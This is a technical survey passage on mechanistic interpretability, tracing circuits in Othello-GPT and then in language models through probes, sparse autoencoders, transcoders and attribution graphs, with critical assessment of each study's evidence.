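Researchers have used these methods to trace parts of how Othello-GPT computes the board from the moves and the next move from the board. The layer numbers below follow the usual convention of counting from 0 to 7, so neuron L1N421 is in the second layer and head 0.2 is the third head in the first layer.

### Finding the empty squares

The simplest circuit computes which squares are empty. The research note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces this circuit, starting with the square B3 in a game where a player fills it on move 30. By the end of layer 0, the reading along the probe's "B3 is blank" direction is already high before that move and low afterwards, so the circuit ends there, although later layers sharpen the difference.

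The researcher then split the reading into the contributions of the embedding, the attention heads and the MLP. On move 30, one MLP neuron, L0N1442, lowers the reading far more than any other. It fires only when a player has just moved to B3. Each of the 60 playable squares seems to have exactly one such "move detector" in layer 0. The researcher counted a neuron as a detector if it contributed more than 100 times the layer's average, and checked by hand that the same neurons fired for the same squares in 20 games. The detectors get their input almost entirely from the token's embedding. It is unclear why the network needs them, since the embedding could point in the "not blank" direction without them.

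After move 30, attention heads have to bring the information forward. On move 31, head 0.2 attends to the position of move 30 and copies a vector that points against "B3 is blank". On move 32, head 0.3 does the same from two positions back. For older moves, the note only suggests candidate heads. Heads 0.0 and 0.7 attend to every second earlier position, starting one move back, and head 0.6 does so starting two moves back, though the note's summary lists head 0.5 instead of 0.6. All eight heads would copy the right information from wherever they attend, but the researcher measured their contributions only for moves one and two back. At move 40, 37 of the 40 moves played are more than two moves back.

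Older moves also give a weak signal for any one square, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over 20 moves gives each a weight of 0.05. Nanda anticipated this and suggested that the MLP in layer 0 might restore the signal, which would be worth testing.

The result is a circuit in Olah's sense, because its parts have clear meanings and their connections can be explained from the weights. It also fits Nanda's definition of a modular circuit, since it starts at the tokens and ends at an interpretable direction. It is less clear whether it is a faithful subgraph, because the note reports no ablations and the circuit could be one of several that mark squares as filled. A simple test would be to remove L0N1442 and see whether B3 still reads as blank on the move that fills it.

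Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a six-layer transformer on 6×6 Othello and found similar parts in it. Zhang replaced its MLPs, one layer at a time, with transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that reproduce an MLP's output using thousands of features, few of them active at once. In layer 0, some features detect a move to a particular square. Others track whether a square is empty by staying active until a player moves there.

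### A head that repeats earlier work

Wong's 6×6 model doesn't fit this pattern. Its head L2H5 writes whether D5 is empty, although the probes can already decode this in layer 0.

The weights show that, from nearly every position, the head attends strongly to the position where a player moved to D5. If no player has moved there yet, it attends to the first position in the game instead. It copies "D5 is filled" from the D5 move and "D5 is empty" from the first position.

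Wong's first attempt to read these weights gave confusing results. Wong had represented the latest move by the difference between two probes, and the first position by the network's original positional vectors, but by layer 2 those vectors no longer identified the first position. The mechanism became clear only when Wong trained new probes for the latest move and for position. A circuit can therefore look uninterpretable because the researcher is representing its inputs with the wrong directions.

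L2H5 fits the definition of a modular circuit unusually well because it has interpretable directions for both its input and its output. But Wong did not ablate it and was unsure why it exists. It may solve the problem of weak signals, since the head attends to a single position and its output therefore does not fade as the game gets longer. If so, ablating it should harm the reading for D5 more in late positions than in early ones.

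### The A4 rule

Colours are harder to compute. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one piece of this computation. On the sixth move of one game, the probe is undecided about C4 after layer 0 but correctly reads it as "theirs" after layer 1. The "C4 is mine" reading after layer 1 is the sum of these contributions:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Stream entering layer 1 | −0.0653 |
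| Attention heads in layer 1 | 0.1932 |
| MLP in layer 1 | −0.7668 |

The change clearly comes from the MLP, and neuron L1N421 accounts for about 37 per cent of it. The neuron's output pushes B4, C4 and D4, the three squares directly below A4, towards "theirs".

The sixth move was to A4, and the neuron responds to that move in two ways. The embedding of the A4 token adds 0.998 to its input. The MLP in layer 0 adds 1.121, mostly through L0N260, the move detector for A4. The neuron's whole input, apart from a constant, is about 3.54, so these two contributions make up 60 per cent of it. Multiplying the shares gives

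$$0.37 \times 0.60 \approx 0.22$$

This is the basis for the note's claim that a rule about A4 explains 20 to 25 per cent of the change.

The calculation is rough because the neuron's output is not proportional to its input. It also leaves out the largest input, 1.504 from the attention heads in layer 0, which the researcher did not interpret. If those heads carry information about B4 and C4, they may belong to the rule, and the true share would be closer to 37 per cent. Two other neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, together contribute another 30 per cent and also push squares below A4 towards "theirs". So a group of similar neurons may explain about two thirds of the change.

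### Thirteen exceptions

The rule makes sense as a guess. A move to A4 often traps discs in the column below, and the next player to move sees those discs as "theirs". But the move may trap discs along the top row or a diagonal instead, leaving the column unchanged. To see what the neuron does then, the researcher looked at 50 games:

| When a player moves to A4 | Games | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 are both theirs | 37 | Fires, correctly |
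| B4 or C4 is blank | 6 | Stays silent |
| Both are filled, but at least one is mine | 7 | Fires, wrongly |

The researcher therefore refined the rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and neither B4 nor C4 is blank, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The neuron follows this version in all 50 games. It fires in 44 of them, and its push is correct for both B4 and C4 in 37 of those (84 per cent).

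The neuron fires in the seven games where the column contains no trapped discs, so it detects a situation in which a move is likely to trap discs. Cao and colleagues overstate what it does when they describe this as a circuit for the flanking rule, their name for the requirement that a move trap discs. In those seven games, the readings for B4 and C4 take longer to settle. In one, C4 reads as "theirs" after layer 1, is undecided after layer 2 and reads correctly as "mine" after layer 3. The readings are correct in all seven games by the end of layer 4.

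To find out how the neuron checks whether B4 is blank, the researcher compared its inputs in the original game with those in a game where B4 was blank:

| Source of L1N421's input | B4 filled | B4 blank |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.998 | 1.16 |
| Attention heads in layer 0 | 1.504 | 0.20 |
| MLP in layer 0 | 1.121 | −0.58 |
| Attention heads in layer 1 | −0.081 | −0.305 |

The note focuses on the MLP in layer 0. One of its neurons, L0N377, inhibits L1N421. L0N377 fires in the five games where a player moves to A4 before anyone has moved to B4. If a player has already moved to B4, heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 carry a strong negative signal from that position that stops L0N377 from firing, so L1N421 can fire.

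This explanation is convincing but incomplete. The MLP's contribution falls by 1.70 between the two games, but the attention heads' direct contribution also falls by 1.30, so the heads may carry information about B4 too. However, the two positions differ in other ways that could affect the comparison. The researcher did not trace how the network checks C4, which was blank in only one of the 50 games.

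The A4 rule meets the definition of a modular circuit because it starts at the tokens and ends at the colour directions for three squares. As with the blank circuit, the evidence comes from attribution and firing patterns, without an ablation. The rule also shows that circuits can overlap in ways a clean interface would prevent. It depends on whether B4 is blank, which the blank circuit computes, but L0N377 computes this separately from the attention heads and sends the result to L1N421. A researcher who fully understood the "blank" direction would therefore still have to find L0N377.

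### Copying colours from earlier moves

Rules like this one handle the latest move, but the network also has to keep track of discs that the move did not touch. Jim Maar proposed that attention heads do this by copying each square's colour from earlier positions, a mechanism he called the previous colour circuit.

Most of the heads are suited to the job because they attend mainly to one player's moves. Their attention patterns hardly vary between games, and they usually give less weight to older moves. Because "mine" and "yours" swap after every move, a head that attends one move back must change "mine" to "yours", while a head that attends two moves back must keep the label the same. Maar found that the heads' weights largely matched these predictions.

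The weights also give extra influence to positions where the square had just flipped. In one game, the attention heads of layer 1 changed the network's reading for D3 at position 19 from "yours" to "mine". They seem to have corrected it using position 16, where D3 had flipped. The MLP in the same layer then changed the reading back to "yours", which was now correct because the latest move had flipped D3 again.

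To measure how much of the heads' output this explains, Maar removed nearly everything from the residual stream except the directions for "mine", "yours" and "flipped", then compared the attention layers' output with their normal output. Over 64,000 games, the two outputs gave the same colour for 81.8 per cent of filled squares. With the "flipped" direction alone, agreement was 76.8 per cent. Using all three directions, it reached 97 per cent for some combinations of layer, position and square.

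Of the mechanisms proposed in Othello-GPT, this one comes closest to Nanda's idea of a modular circuit. Its input is the board as represented at earlier positions, and its output is the board as represented at the current position. Maar's experiment also comes close to testing screening off directly, because it keeps the interface and discards the rest. The readings matched the heads' normal output 81.8 per cent of the time. That is well above chance if guessing would match about half the time, but nearly one reading in five depended on something Maar removed. Some of those mismatches may come from the direction for "a player just moved here", which he forgot to include. The match rate doesn't measure how often the copied colour was right.

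Maar himself thinks the circuit is best understood as a rough approximation of something more complicated.

### Neurons that should have flipped discs

If attention copies the old colours, the MLPs plausibly work out which discs the latest move flips. Nanda had seen a sign of this in one position, where the MLPs contributed little to most colour readings but strongly affected a stripe of discs that the opponent had just taken. L1N1411, the neuron that corrected D3 in Maar's example, also seemed to fit this role, because its input weights match a move to H7, G6 or F5 that traps discs along the diagonal ending at C2.

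Maar tried to generalise from such examples. He defined a rule for each possible flip, based on the disc at the far end of the line, the direction of the line and the number of discs to flip. He assigned a neuron to a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. For each move, he then replaced every neuron's activation with its average, except for neurons assigned to a rule that applied to that move. If those neurons do the flipping, the network should still mark the right discs as flipped.

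The remaining neurons did no better than a baseline in which Maar replaced every neuron, except in later layers, where so many neurons belonged to some rule that much of the layer was left intact.

Here the assigned neurons were not sufficient, but they might still be necessary, with many weaker neurons also contributing. Maar also assigned neurons without considering what each one writes, and neurons that fire in the same situation can write different things. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, only two of the four neurons whose firing best matched "G2 has just flipped" write that G2 is "theirs". Maar says his code may also contain a bug, because he checked it thoroughly only on the L1N1411 example, where it worked.

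The earlier colour circuit has some support, but the proposed flipping circuit failed the faithfulness test, even though individual neurons looked convincing. The paper on rule-based neurons therefore overstates the result when it credits Maar with identifying "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move.

### From the board to a legal move

The downstream circuits start at the board and promote legal moves. The simplest example is L5N1393, the neuron that led Nanda to the "mine" and "yours" labels. It responds to the diagonal from C0 to E2 and raises the logit of C0. About 64 per cent of its input vector's squared length lies in the space of the board directions. Those directions span 124 of the stream's 512 dimensions, so the figure for a random vector would be about 24 per cent. L5N1393 is close to the single-neuron circuits that Nanda hoped for, although the diagonal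 alone doesn't determine when it fires.

Lin and colleagues, whose 2024 work the paper on rule-based neurons extends, looked for more neurons like L5N1393. They defined a board pattern as an arrangement along a line that makes a move legal, such as the diagonal that L5N1393 detects. There are 1,036 such patterns. They found 610 neurons that each detect one or more patterns for a single move, with an F1 score above 0.99 on 60,000 boards. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons cover 75.2 per cent of the patterns, or 90.6 per cent if the F1 threshold is lowered to 0.9.

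The true coverage may be even higher. Counting patterns for all 64 squares gives exactly 1,036, but 76 of these can't occur because they would make a move legal on one of the four centre squares, which start full. If Lin and colleagues included those 76 in the total, their neurons cover about 81 per cent of the 960 possible patterns. A neuron that fires for any of several patterns covers all of them, so a covered pattern doesn't necessarily have its own neuron.

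The neurons also have a small effect on the output. Removing one in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 per cent on average, while the probabilities of other squares changed by only 0.03 per cent. The effect may be small because several neurons support the same move.

In layer 7, the effect reverses, and removing a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by an average of 15 per cent. These neurons fire when the move is legal but lower its logit. Lin and colleagues suggest that this comes from training on random games, where every legal move is equally likely. Suppose each pattern adds 3 to a move's logit. A move that is legal along two lines would then score 6 when it should score the same as a move legal along one, and a suppressing neuron could bring it back down.

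Whether these neurons belong in the circuit depends on its purpose, as with the Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2. The circuit can leave them out if it only has to rank a legal move first, but it probably needs them to reproduce the network's probabilities.

### Removing the neurons for one pattern

The paper on rule-based neurons made a more specific test by training a small decision tree for each neuron, with up to four questions about the board, the latest move and which discs had just flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained at least 70 per cent of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

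For each playable square, they then chose two patterns that make it a legal move, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They zeroed the neurons whose trees matched one pattern and measured how far the move's probability fell. If the trees are right, the probability should fall a lot when that pattern makes the move legal and only a little when the other one does. The second pair of columns leaves out the 12 squares around the centre, where the results were weaker.

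| Effect on the move's probability | All 60 squares: target pattern | All 60 squares: control | 48 squares: target pattern | 48 squares: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons clearly matter more for the patterns they match. But the 5- to 10-fold difference in the paper's summary comes from the stricter measures on the 48 squares, and the average fall differs by only a factor of two. Even on those squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases, so the network must have other ways to identify it as legal, as the researchers acknowledge.

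These neurons read the board and write a move, so they make a reasonable modular circuit, though an incomplete one. Sets for neighbouring patterns also seem to share neurons, which would explain why removing one set affects the control pattern.

### Legal moves without the late stream

The same paper offers good evidence that the board has a single linear representation. At the end of layer 5, a probe recovered the board with 99.4 per cent accuracy. When the researchers removed that probe's directions and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33 per cent, which is chance for three classes, so nothing else in the stream at that position seems to encode the board linearly.

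Another of Maar's experiments complicates the idea that layers 5 and 6 read the board at the current position and write the legal moves straight to the output. He let the attention heads of layer 7 run as usual, then removed everything that layers 1 to 6 had written to the stream at the current position, so the last MLP and the unembedding received only the outputs of layer 0 and the layer 7 heads.

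The network still predicted legal moves well. Across 1,024 games, the share of top predictions that were illegal rose from 0.007 to 0.061 per cent. If Maar tested every position, errors rose from about 4 to 37 in roughly 60,000 predictions. A stricter measure, the F1 score for the whole set of legal moves, fell from 0.993 to 0.961.

Layers 1 to 6 are still needed, because the heads of layer 7 read their output, both at earlier positions and at the current one. But this result does mean that the *direct* path from neurons like L5N1393 to the output is mostly dispensable. The heads may copy a nearly finished list of legal moves, or they may copy the board, from which the last MLP then computes the moves. Maar's experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. He looked for similar shortcuts elsewhere in the network and didn't find any.

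The result shows that direct attribution to logits can overstate how much a legal prediction depends on a neuron. L5N1393 writes towards C0, so attribution credits it with part of C0's logit, but another route would often produce a legal prediction without that contribution. An account of the downstream circuit has to include the heads in layer 7 as well as the neurons that recognise patterns.

### A bag of heuristics?

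Lin and colleagues think, based on the A4 rule and the pattern neurons, that Othello-GPT works out the board using many independent rules, which they call a bag of heuristics. In their view, each rule covers a small part of the board and is only probably right, but the errors cancel when the network adds the rules up. They do not rule out that the network also learned a single compact algorithm.

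Other observations fit the hypothesis. The probe's readings for many squares rise and fall from layer to layer, which may come from rules correcting one another, unless it is an artefact of the probe. Some "clock neurons" respond to the move number rather than to which moves the players made. They could help predict legal moves, because edges and corners are more often available late in the game. If the network uses them this way, they bypass the board, since the move number has no bearing on legality once the board is known. The network also makes occasional errors that an exact algorithm would not.

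Later studies support parts of this account. The decision trees show that many neurons follow simple rules, and replacing those neurons with their trees' predictions kept the network accurate. But the trees fit more than half of the layer 5 neurons poorly, and Maar regards his failed flipping circuit as mild evidence that individual neurons don't carry out interpretable rules.

Zhang suggests that the units of analysis are part of the problem. A single neuron may take part in several rules, which a transcoder can separate. Zhang fitted decision trees to transcoder features and found that the share with near-perfect rules fell steeply with depth. The picture changes with a lower threshold:

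| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features with F1 above 0.99 (%) | 58.1 | 16.7 | 10.4 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Features with F1 above 0.90 (%) | 85 | 76 | 68 | 49 | 58 | 71 |

Decision trees describe most features in the last layer fairly well, but Zhang notes that they are often too deep for people to understand. For 13 to 20 per cent of features, the researcher's list of yes-or-no questions seems to have lacked the right concept. Both results make it hard to tell a complicated rule from a computation that isn't rule-like. Zhang considers tracing complete circuits through this model an open challenge, because a circuit diagram explains little if people can't interpret the nodes in the middle.

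The hypothesis is about how the network computes the board state, so it is compatible with the network having a model of the board. A collection of fallible rules can produce an accurate board, just as L1N421 can misfire without the final reading for C4 being wrong. Zhang cites Yuan and Søgaard as arguing that Othello models rely on local heuristics instead of a coherent world model, but they concluded the opposite, and they found that their seven models had learned highly similar board features.

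It is also unclear whether a bag of heuristics differs from an algorithm. A short program could generate a move detector for every square and a pattern neuron for every line, much as a loop repeats one operation in many places. If the network's rules follow such a scheme, they are a compact algorithm written out in full for each square. A rule that worked anywhere on the board would not necessarily need fewer resources, because the network would still have to apply it everywhere at once.

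The move detectors and pattern neurons look regular enough for this. The evidence is much thinner for the rules that compute colours, since the A4 rule is one worked example and the attempt to list the flipping rules failed. Lin and colleagues proposed rebuilding Othello-GPT by hand from the rules that researchers discover, which would show whether those rules are sufficient. The decision-tree replacements partly test this, but they left the attention heads and all the poorly explained neurons in place.

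## Modular circuits in language models

Researchers studying language models have no equivalent of the true Othello board to check a circuit against. Instead, they usually choose a narrow task in which the model has to work out an intermediate fact that they already know. *Fact Finding*, a 2023 study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses this approach to examine how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays.

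### Looking up an athlete's sport

Each prompt contained one example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by a similar sentence about another athlete for the model to complete. The team used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and kept only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent. One part of a name is rarely enough to identify someone, so the model has to combine "Tim" and "Duncan" before it can recall that Tim Duncan plays basketball.

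The team used path patching to work backwards from the logits and found that a few attention heads write the answer. These heads attend mostly to the last token of the athlete's name, so the sport must already be in the residual stream at that token. The most important head was L16H20, in layer 16. The next five most important heads read L16H20's output at the name, and much of their contribution came from it.

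The team then made a probe from the model's own weights by multiplying L16H20's value and output weights by the unembedding, which gives one direction for each sport. This probe picked the right sport for 98 per cent of the athletes when it replaced all the computation from layer 16 onwards at the name. A trained probe might rely on something the model doesn't use, but L16H20 reads along these directions by construction.

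The same probe was about 90 per cent accurate by layer 6, and its accuracy levelled off around layer 8. The team could therefore ignore most of the network and concentrate on the first few layers, where the computation could be simplified in two ways. Removing the text before the name did little harm, which suggests that the model looks up the sport whether or not the prompt calls for it. Replacing the output of every attention head from layer 2 onwards with its average also did little harm, although ablating the heads in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic. With both simplifications, the probe was 85 per cent accurate at layer 6 and reached 94 per cent when the team kept more layers.

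The resulting circuit has three stages. Layers 0 and 1 combine the parts of the name at its last token. For two-token names, the result is roughly the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, and "Duncan" has a different vector in each role. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn that sum into a representation of the athlete, and attention head L16H20 extracts the sport from it.

The circuit specifies what goes into those five MLPs and what comes out, but treats everything in between as a single unexplained function. The team could have chosen almost any layer from 4 to 15 as the end point. The MLPs in layers 8, 11 and 13 had a large effect on what L16H20 reads, and the team hypothesizes that they strengthen an answer that earlier layers have already found. Accuracy alone can't confirm this, because it can plateau while later MLPs are still strengthening the answer.

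*Fact Finding* shows how much an intermediate probe can shorten a problem, but it studied only one relation with three possible answers, and the team had to know in advance that "sport" was the variable to look for. Researchers have since moved towards methods that learn thousands or millions of candidate variables at once.

### A dictionary of possible interfaces

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions $v_i$ and rewrites an activation $x$ as

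$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is how active feature $i$ is, $b$ is a constant vector and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Each feature is a candidate interface, since one circuit may set $f_i$ and others may read along $v_i$. Nobody has to guess the variable beforehand, but somebody still has to work out what each feature represents.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used such dictionaries to study how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B make verbs agree with their subjects. The nodes in their circuits are individual features and error terms. They estimated each node's effect on the choice of verb with integrated gradients, kept the nodes above a threshold, and then did the same for edges.

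The circuit for continuing "The girls that the teacher sees" with "have" has two routes. In the first, some features detect whether the subject is plural, and later features promote matching verbs. The second starts the same way, but features that mark the end of a clause help carry the subject's number forward to the verb's position. Gemma also has features that track the number of a noun phrase until the phrase ends. Each model uses largely the same circuit when a prepositional phrase separates subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". "The subject is plural" therefore looks like a real interface, because the models use it in more than one kind of sentence.

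However, these diagrams leave out most of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues chose small circuits, of 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, so that they could label every node. Each had a faithfulness of 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the score with everything ablated and 1 is the score of the full model. Larger circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the performance, whereas circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes to account for half.

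That comparison favors the features, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. An error node counts as one node, but it is a whole vector that may contain many features the dictionary missed. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely damaged the models' performance. The faithfulness scores also exclude the first third of the circuit, because early features often respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words from the training sentences.

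Marks and colleagues also ran a practical test that doesn't depend on these scores. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses in data where gender predicted the profession perfectly. A person then read descriptions of the features in the classifier's circuit, and the researchers ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. The classifier generalised better afterwards, so features can evidently be good enough to edit even when the circuit is incomplete.

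### Transcoders

Autoencoder features are hard to trace through an MLP layer because a feature before the layer may affect a feature after it through thousands of neurons, and the size of the effect changes with the input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching might show that this feature activates a later feature on one prompt, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature.

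Transcoders, like those Zhang used on an Othello model, avoid this by imitating the MLP layer instead of describing its output. Each feature has an encoder vector, which it uses to read the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which it writes. If feature $i$ has activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, and a feature $j$ in a later layer has encoder vector $e_j$, then the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token is

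$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

Suppose $d_i = (1, 2)$ and $e_j = (0.5, 0.4)$. Their dot product is 1.3, so the edge contributes 2.6 when $z_i$ is 2 and 0 when feature $i$ is inactive. The dot product depends only on the weights, so only $z_i$ changes from prompt to prompt. For an edge that passes through an attention head, the contribution also depends on how much the head attends to the source token and how the head's weights transform the information it copies.

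This separates the direction a circuit writes from the direction other components use to read its output, whereas a single probe combines the two. It also lets researchers look for every component that could read a feature, without running the model. Transcoder features seem no less interpretable than autoencoder features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features to be interpretable.

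### Anthropic's attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) extended this to whole models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. It used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If several layers strengthen the same feature, a cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole process with one feature.

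Replacing a model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of prompts, which is too inaccurate to explain any particular output. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output at every layer and token. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt.

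An attribution graph describes this corrected model. It has four kinds of node:

| Node | Meaning | Has incoming edges? |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | A token of the prompt | No |
| Feature | An active transcoder feature at one token | Yes |
| Error | What the transcoder got wrong at one layer and token | No |
| Logit | A possible next token | Yes |

The weight of an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

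$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell}^\top\, J_\ell\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_{s,\ell}$ the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ the encoder vector of the target. The sum covers the layers between the two features. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a vector travels from the source's token to the target's, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Along the residual stream alone, it leaves the vector unchanged apart from normalisation.

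For example, suppose a feature with activation 2 writes vectors at two layers, and their dot products with the target's encoder are 0.3 and 0.5. The edge contributes $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$ to the target's input. If a token embedding adds 0.7 and an error node subtracts 0.4, the total input is 1.9, and the target becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. Every feature's input is a sum of contributions like these, as a probe's score is.

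One of the prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying the right first letter in the right place. Those connect to features for saying "DAG", which connect to the logit. The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Their default pruning removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.

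### What the edges and error nodes hide

Because the attention weights stay fixed, a graph shows what attention heads copy but not why they attend where they do. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show that an induction head attends to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question can trace the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt without showing how the model identified the right option.

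Error nodes affect later features but have no inputs, so tracing a path backwards stops when it reaches one. In one example graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the output went back to the tokens of the prompt, and the other 39 per cent started at error nodes. When a request for malware contained scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were errors. The researchers could see the features behind the model's refusal but could not find out what had activated them.

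A more basic question for modular circuits is whether the same features appear again on other prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries made the features narrower still. The researchers therefore group related features by hand, so the interface in a published diagram is often one of these groups.

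The results for addition are more encouraging. Features for sums ending in 5 receive input from features for "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and other pairs of final digits, and they promote answers with the right last digit. Several small circuits share this interface, and the connections appear in the weights across many sums. Researchers can test every pair of two-digit numbers, which helps, but when they looked only at example texts, they mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5.

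Interventions support the graphs over short distances. When the researchers ablated a feature in the real model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences shown in the graph. When they disturbed both the real model and the corrected replacement, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In the case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features and reported the layer where the intervention worked best. Choosing the layer this way makes a positive result easier to get, as does choosing the scale freely in Othello.

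### Counting characters to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens with no record of their length, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains. This is the best worked example for this report because a short program can compute that intermediate quantity, as with the Othello board, which gives researchers something close to a known correct answer to check against.

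In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit and the model should start a new line. To do this, the model needs the current line's character count, the line width, the space remaining and the length of the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching, but made little progress. They had trained probes for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They also didn't expect the model to represent the line width only at newline tokens. They learned which variables to look for from an attribution graph, much as Nanda got the idea of "mine" and "yours" from a single neuron.

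The features also suggested that the count doesn't lie along one direction, even though a linear regression on the stream after layer 1 predicts it with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Ten features cover overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. When the researchers averaged the stream for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variance.

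Two experiments tested this six-dimensional interface. In the first, ablating it had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. The second replaced the part of the residual stream that represents a count of 42 characters with the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Changing only those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model ended the line.

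#### The circuit that reads the count

Attention heads compare the count with the line width, and a simplified version in two dimensions shows why a curve helps. Represent the count $i$ by the point $(\cos i\theta, \sin i\theta)$ and the width $k$ by $(\cos k\theta, \sin k\theta)$. If a head's weights rotate the first point by an angle $r\theta$, its dot product with the second is

$$\cos\big((k - i - r)\,\theta\big)$$

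For suitable $\theta$, this is highest when exactly $r$ characters remain, for any line width. If the model stored each number along a single direction, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and $i \times k$ has no peak near the end of the line.

The heads in Haiku do something similar with their more complicated curves. Each attends most strongly to the previous newline when a certain number of characters remain. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets add up to a clear signal. That signal lies mostly in two dimensions, and the researchers could also change the prediction by editing the signal in those dimensions.

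Near the end of the model, the space remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. A single flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

#### The circuit that computes it

The upstream circuit is less tidy. Each of several heads in layer 0 attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Suppose a head does this for 4 tokens and then covers the last 8. Tokens average about four characters, so the head would contribute an estimate of about 16 characters early in the line and about 48 once the newline is out of range, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in layer 0 together estimate the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and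 adding heads from layer 1 raises it to 0.97.

Some of these heads also attend to the string "@@" in lists of code changes, where it marks a sensible place to start counting. As expected from this behavior, inserting "@@" into the ordinary prompt drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the line break mostly looked like code or delimiters.

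This is the clearest language-model example of what Nanda had in mind. Researchers identified an intermediate quantity, showed that changing it changes the output, and studied the components on either side. However, the interface is a curve, so a search for one direction per feature would have described it badly. Parts of the circuit are still unknown, including how the model determines the line width when earlier lines vary in length. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies the same set-up to open models and finds that size alone doesn't determine how well a model breaks lines, so the circuit may not be as clean in other models.

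### When the dictionary skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders are meant to combine layers that repeat the same computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that they also combine layers that perform different computations, which would remove the intermediate variables that modular circuits depend on.

The argument starts with a network built by hand to compute

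$$(a \oplus b)\ \text{and}\ (c \oplus d)$$

where each input is 1 or −1. Four neurons in the first layer work out whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$. One neuron in the second layer checks whether both are true. The two exclusive ors are a perfect interface, because the second layer's neuron reads nothing else.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly using no features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, where four features detected the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. Per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer's output, kept the two steps separate.

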